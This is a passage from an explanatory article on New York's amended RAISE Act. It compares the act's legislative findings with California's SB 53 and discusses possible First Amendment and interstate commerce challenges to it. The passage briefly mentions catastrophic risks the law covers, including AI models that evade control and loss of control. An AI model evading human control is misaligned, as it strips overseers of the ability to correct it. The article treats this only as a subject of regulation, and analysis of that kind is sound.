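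ASSET will also help enforce state laws on how chatbots respond to users who express suicidal thoughts, on chatbot features that could harm children, and on intimate images made or altered with AI. It will develop policy proposals and give technical help to other investigators in the attorney general's office. Complaints about chatbots and fake images will probably arrive far more often than reports of critical safety incidents, so the unit may have to set time aside to read developers' frameworks before anything goes wrong. The unit was still hiring when James announced it, about six weeks before the act was due to take effect.

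## What reasons does the amended law give for itself?

The amended act opens with ten findings that New York took from SB 53, several of them word for word. They make a case for getting more information from AI developers. The legislature cited no study, incident or expert in them, and it gave no reason for replacing the June bill. It also left out the argument Bores had relied on most, that competition pushes companies to cut their safety testing.

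### Ten of California's sixteen findings

The table compares the findings in the New York State Assembly's *A. 9449* (2026) with those in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), leaving out differences in state names.

| | New York's finding, paraphrased | Change from SB 53 | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York leads the world in AI innovation and research | None | Factual claim |
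| 2 | AI could bring wide benefits, for example in medicine, wildfire prevention and climate modeling | "Climate science" became "climate modeling" | Prediction |
| 3 | By building up good evidence, policymakers can protect consumers, use industry's expertise and recognize leading safety practices | Omits "align incentives to" | Prediction |
| 4 | Companies study their technology's effects, and the public would trust it more if it knew more about what frontier AI can do | None | Prediction |
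| 5 | Transparency can also improve accountability, competition and trust | None | Prediction |
| 6 | Incident reporting helps people understand and monitor AI's effects after release | Adds "understanding" | Factual claim |
| 7 | There is concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks unless developers are careful | Omits the causes and examples of risk | Factual claim about what people fear |
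| 8 | Major developers already publish frameworks, but not all developers disclose enough, so disclosure must be compulsory | "Reporting" became "information" and "disclosures" | Factual claims, then a value judgment |
| 9 | Government needs prompt incident reports to learn of new risks and monitor dangerous capabilities | Omits "assess, and respond" | Value judgment and prediction |
| 10 | The legislature intends more transparency, and safety will partly depend on developers taking care in proportion to the risks | "But" became "and" | Statement of intent and prediction |

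The legislature cited no evidence for the main factual claims, which are in findings 1, 6, 7 and 8. California has a better claim than New York to lead the world, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. The California expert report supports the finding on incident reporting, but neither state's legislators included the report's warning about underreporting.

Some of the small edits change the meaning. New York's drafters cut "align incentives," the closest California's findings came to Bores's argument about competition. California's last finding declared an intent to create more transparency, "but collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care. New York changed "but" to "and," which removes the concession that transparency isn't enough. The drafters may have removed "assess, and respond" only because New York's reports go to its financial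 regulator instead of an emergency agency.

### The six findings New York left out

Two of the six refer to the experts who advised Newsom. In one, California's legislature credited them with "sound principles" for AI policy. In the other, it cited their report and testimony from its own hearings as evidence that more capable models could pose catastrophic risks. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented SB 53 as enacting the group's recommendations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also traced key elements of the law to the report.

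New York's legislators named no source in place of the other state's advisers, although Gounardes and Bores had quoted the advisers' report in three press releases. The legislators might reasonably have thought it odd to credit another state's advisers.

New York also dropped a finding that whistleblower protections are a key way to increase transparency, which would not have fit because the New York law has no such protections. Another omitted finding called for legislation that tracks the most advanced AI while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. New York copied the $500 million revenue test, which serves that aim, but left out the finding that explains it.

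The remaining two omissions are a general statement that AI policy should balance benefits against risks, and a warning that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation. The warning would have helped sponsors who feared that California's law would become the upper limit on AI regulation.

### "There is concern"

Only Finding 7 directly states why advanced AI might be dangerous enough to regulate. Its main clause is "there is concern", which is true if any informed person is worried, and many are, including Bengio and the companies that have warned about their own models. The legislature took no position on how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it might come, or whether any existing model could cause one.

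The sponsors had been much bolder. Bores told Pluribus News that he wanted to stop anyone from hijacking frontier models to produce biological, chemical or nuclear attacks, and Gounardes told senators that AI was already "fully capable" of helping to make such weapons. The finding is easier to defend than Gounardes's claim because experts disagree so much, but it gives readers who doubt the danger no reason to change their minds.

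California's version was slightly more informative because it described risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", with hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The New York sponsors had quoted the same dangers, along with job losses, from Bengio's report. Cutting these examples from New York's finding didn't narrow the law, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control.

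The finding also fits the June bill better than the amended act. It attributes the danger to systems developed without "careful diligence and reasonable precaution", but the amendment removed the June bill's requirement that developers' precautions be reasonable.

### Voluntary disclosure

Finding 8 is the most specific of the ten, and it is testable. The legislature found that major developers had made it a best practice to publish safety frameworks, but that "not all developers" were giving information "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The second part would be true if even one developer withheld information. Whether the information is sufficient depends on how much the public needs, which is partly a value judgment.

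The California experts had cited low openness scores that could have supported it. But those scores dated from 2024, and so many companies adopted frameworks in 2025 that the scores were out of date by the time New York acted.

Copying the finding also created a timing problem. When California adopted it in September 2025, no American state required these frameworks. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, five days before Bores introduced the amending bill, and had been in force for almost three months when Hochul signed that bill. By then, large developers subject to California's law had to publish a framework. To justify a second law, New York needed to show that California's was incomplete or poorly enforced, or that it missed some companies, but the findings don't mention California's law.

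Some of the companies least likely to disclose may fall outside New York's framework requirement. City & State noted that AI companies in countries such as China generally have lower revenue, but that the June bill's spending test would have covered them. The amended act requires frameworks only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it may not fully close the gap described in finding 8.

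Bores had made a stronger version of this argument for the original bill. In a statement quoted in the Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, he said companies had promised to write safety plans, but no law required them to write the plans, make them reasonable or follow them. Finding 8 covers only disclosure, not the quality of the plans.

### Why the findings don't explain the replacement

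Hochul had criticized the June bill as too vague and praised a common standard with California. The findings contain neither reason, nor any explanation of the parts New York added, such as registration and fees. Both laws make almost the same case for prompt reporting, but California allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours. Berman and Oberfield observed that Hochul also wanted to "dampen the sting of liability". The act preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm, but no finding supports that clause.

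The New York State Assembly's *A09449 Summary* states that the bill implements transparency requirements and creates an office for "oversite" of developers, but doesn't explain why the June text had to be replaced.

The amended law's findings begin with New York's leadership and AI's benefits, and catastrophe comes seventh. The tone is very different from that of Bores's March 2025 memo, in which he wrote about preventing AI from killing everyone and called his four demands the "bare minimum". The sponsors' names on the amending bills don't show that they preferred the new account, because the original sponsors usually carry a chapter amendment no matter who asked for it, according to Reinvent Albany. The findings probably came with the California text that Hochul substituted in her markup.

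It is hard to tell from the votes whether legislators found the new reasons persuasive. PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*, a bill-tracking page, records that the Senate passed S8828 by 58 to 1. The Senate had passed the much stricter June bill by the same margin.

### What findings do in court

Findings don't impose duties. Courts may consult them if a law's operative words are unclear, but can't use them to override a clear provision. The RAISE Act's findings are easy to miss because they are in the first section of chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, outside the article that the chapter adds to the General Business Law.

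The legislative findings in other New York laws sometimes include instructions or evidence. Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 961-A* reproduces findings on a Long Island estuary reserve, which include an instruction not to interpret the law as requiring certain environmental studies. In Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 846-J*, on car theft, legislators reported more than 160,000 stolen vehicles a year, at a cost of over $700 million. In Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 90*, on local nuisance laws that deterred victims from calling the police, they cited court rulings and federal guidance. There are no statistics on AI catastrophes like those on car theft, but the legislature could have cited test results or expert reports in the RAISE Act.

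The RAISE Act's findings could still affect the rules that the new state office writes. Any extra reporting requirements must be "consistent with the underlying purpose of this article", and the findings are good evidence of that purpose. If the office wanted to make developers report thefts of model weights before anyone gets hurt, it could rely on finding 9, that authorities must learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks".

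A developer challenging such a rule could cite *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions adopted by a state health council. Legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on such restrictions, and the court held that the council had made policy that was the legislature's to make. The office would have a stronger defense than the council had, because the act expressly mentions additional reporting.

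Gounardes has proposed giving the office clearer authority on another point. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), which he introduced on 15 May, would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to consult developers, academics and others, and review the standards every year. The state could then enforce the care that is only a hope in finding 10. The bill would also bring back the word "unreasonable", but regulators would spell out its meaning in advance instead of leaving that to a court.

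### Compelled speech

In December 2025, Trump ordered officials to look for state AI laws whose disclosure duties might violate the First Amendment, which limits a government's power to make people speak. The RAISE Act makes large developers publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. A developer could object that a risk assessment is an opinion on a disputed subject.

Much would depend on which test a court applied. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its services if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and not too burdensome. The federal appeals court that covers New York applied this lenient test in 2001 when it upheld Vermont's labeling requirement for lamps containing mercury. The appeals court that covers California was stricter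 in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), ruling that California had probably gone too far in making social media companies report how they define and handle subjects such as hate speech and disinformation.

New York would want to compare its law to the mercury labels. A model's name, its release date and the result of a particular test are plain facts. A company's judgment that its model poses an acceptable risk of catastrophe looks more like the reports in the California case, though the company chooses its own method and wording.

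Thin findings could hurt the state in a First Amendment challenge. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court required a compelled disclosure to address a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical". The words "there is concern" wouldn't prove such a harm by themselves. In 1996 the appeals court covering New York blocked a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because Vermont relied on consumers' interest in knowing and didn't claim that a health or safety concern had prompted the law. New York's findings on public trust would be open to the same attack, so its lawyers would need to rely on the findings about catastrophic risk and incident reporting.

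The state's lawyers could go beyond the findings, however, and submit expert testimony, Bengio's report or developers' own system cards. And detailed findings don't guarantee success. Congress wrote long ones for a 1992 law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations, but the Supreme Court sent the case back for more evidence in 1994 and upheld the law only in 1997. Findings can even help a challenger. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court used Vermont's own findings to show that the state wanted to weaken drug companies' marketing because it disliked their message. New York's bland findings give a challenger little evidence of such a motive.

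### Interstate commerce

The Constitution also limits state laws that burden trade between states, and Trump's order told federal lawyers to consider suing on that ground too. Courts generally uphold a law that treats local and outside businesses alike unless its burden on that trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. A challenger would therefore have to show more than that New York's law affects companies in California.

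Copying SB 53 reduces both the extra burden on companies that already comply in California and the extra benefit New York can claim. The findings don't help a court measure either, since they contain no estimate of costs or of how much risk the act would remove.

The exemption for universities may be more vulnerable, because courts are much harder on laws that favor local institutions over outside competitors. The March 2025 text, published by the New York State Senate, exempted academic research at any accredited college or university. The amended act exempts it only at those in New York. If Columbia and Stanford each trained a frontier model for research and made it available in New York, Stanford could have to comply while Columbia would not. The act's findings don't explain the difference. The problem is hypothetical until a university trains a model that large. If a court did strike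 down the exemption, the act's severability clause should keep the other provisions in force.
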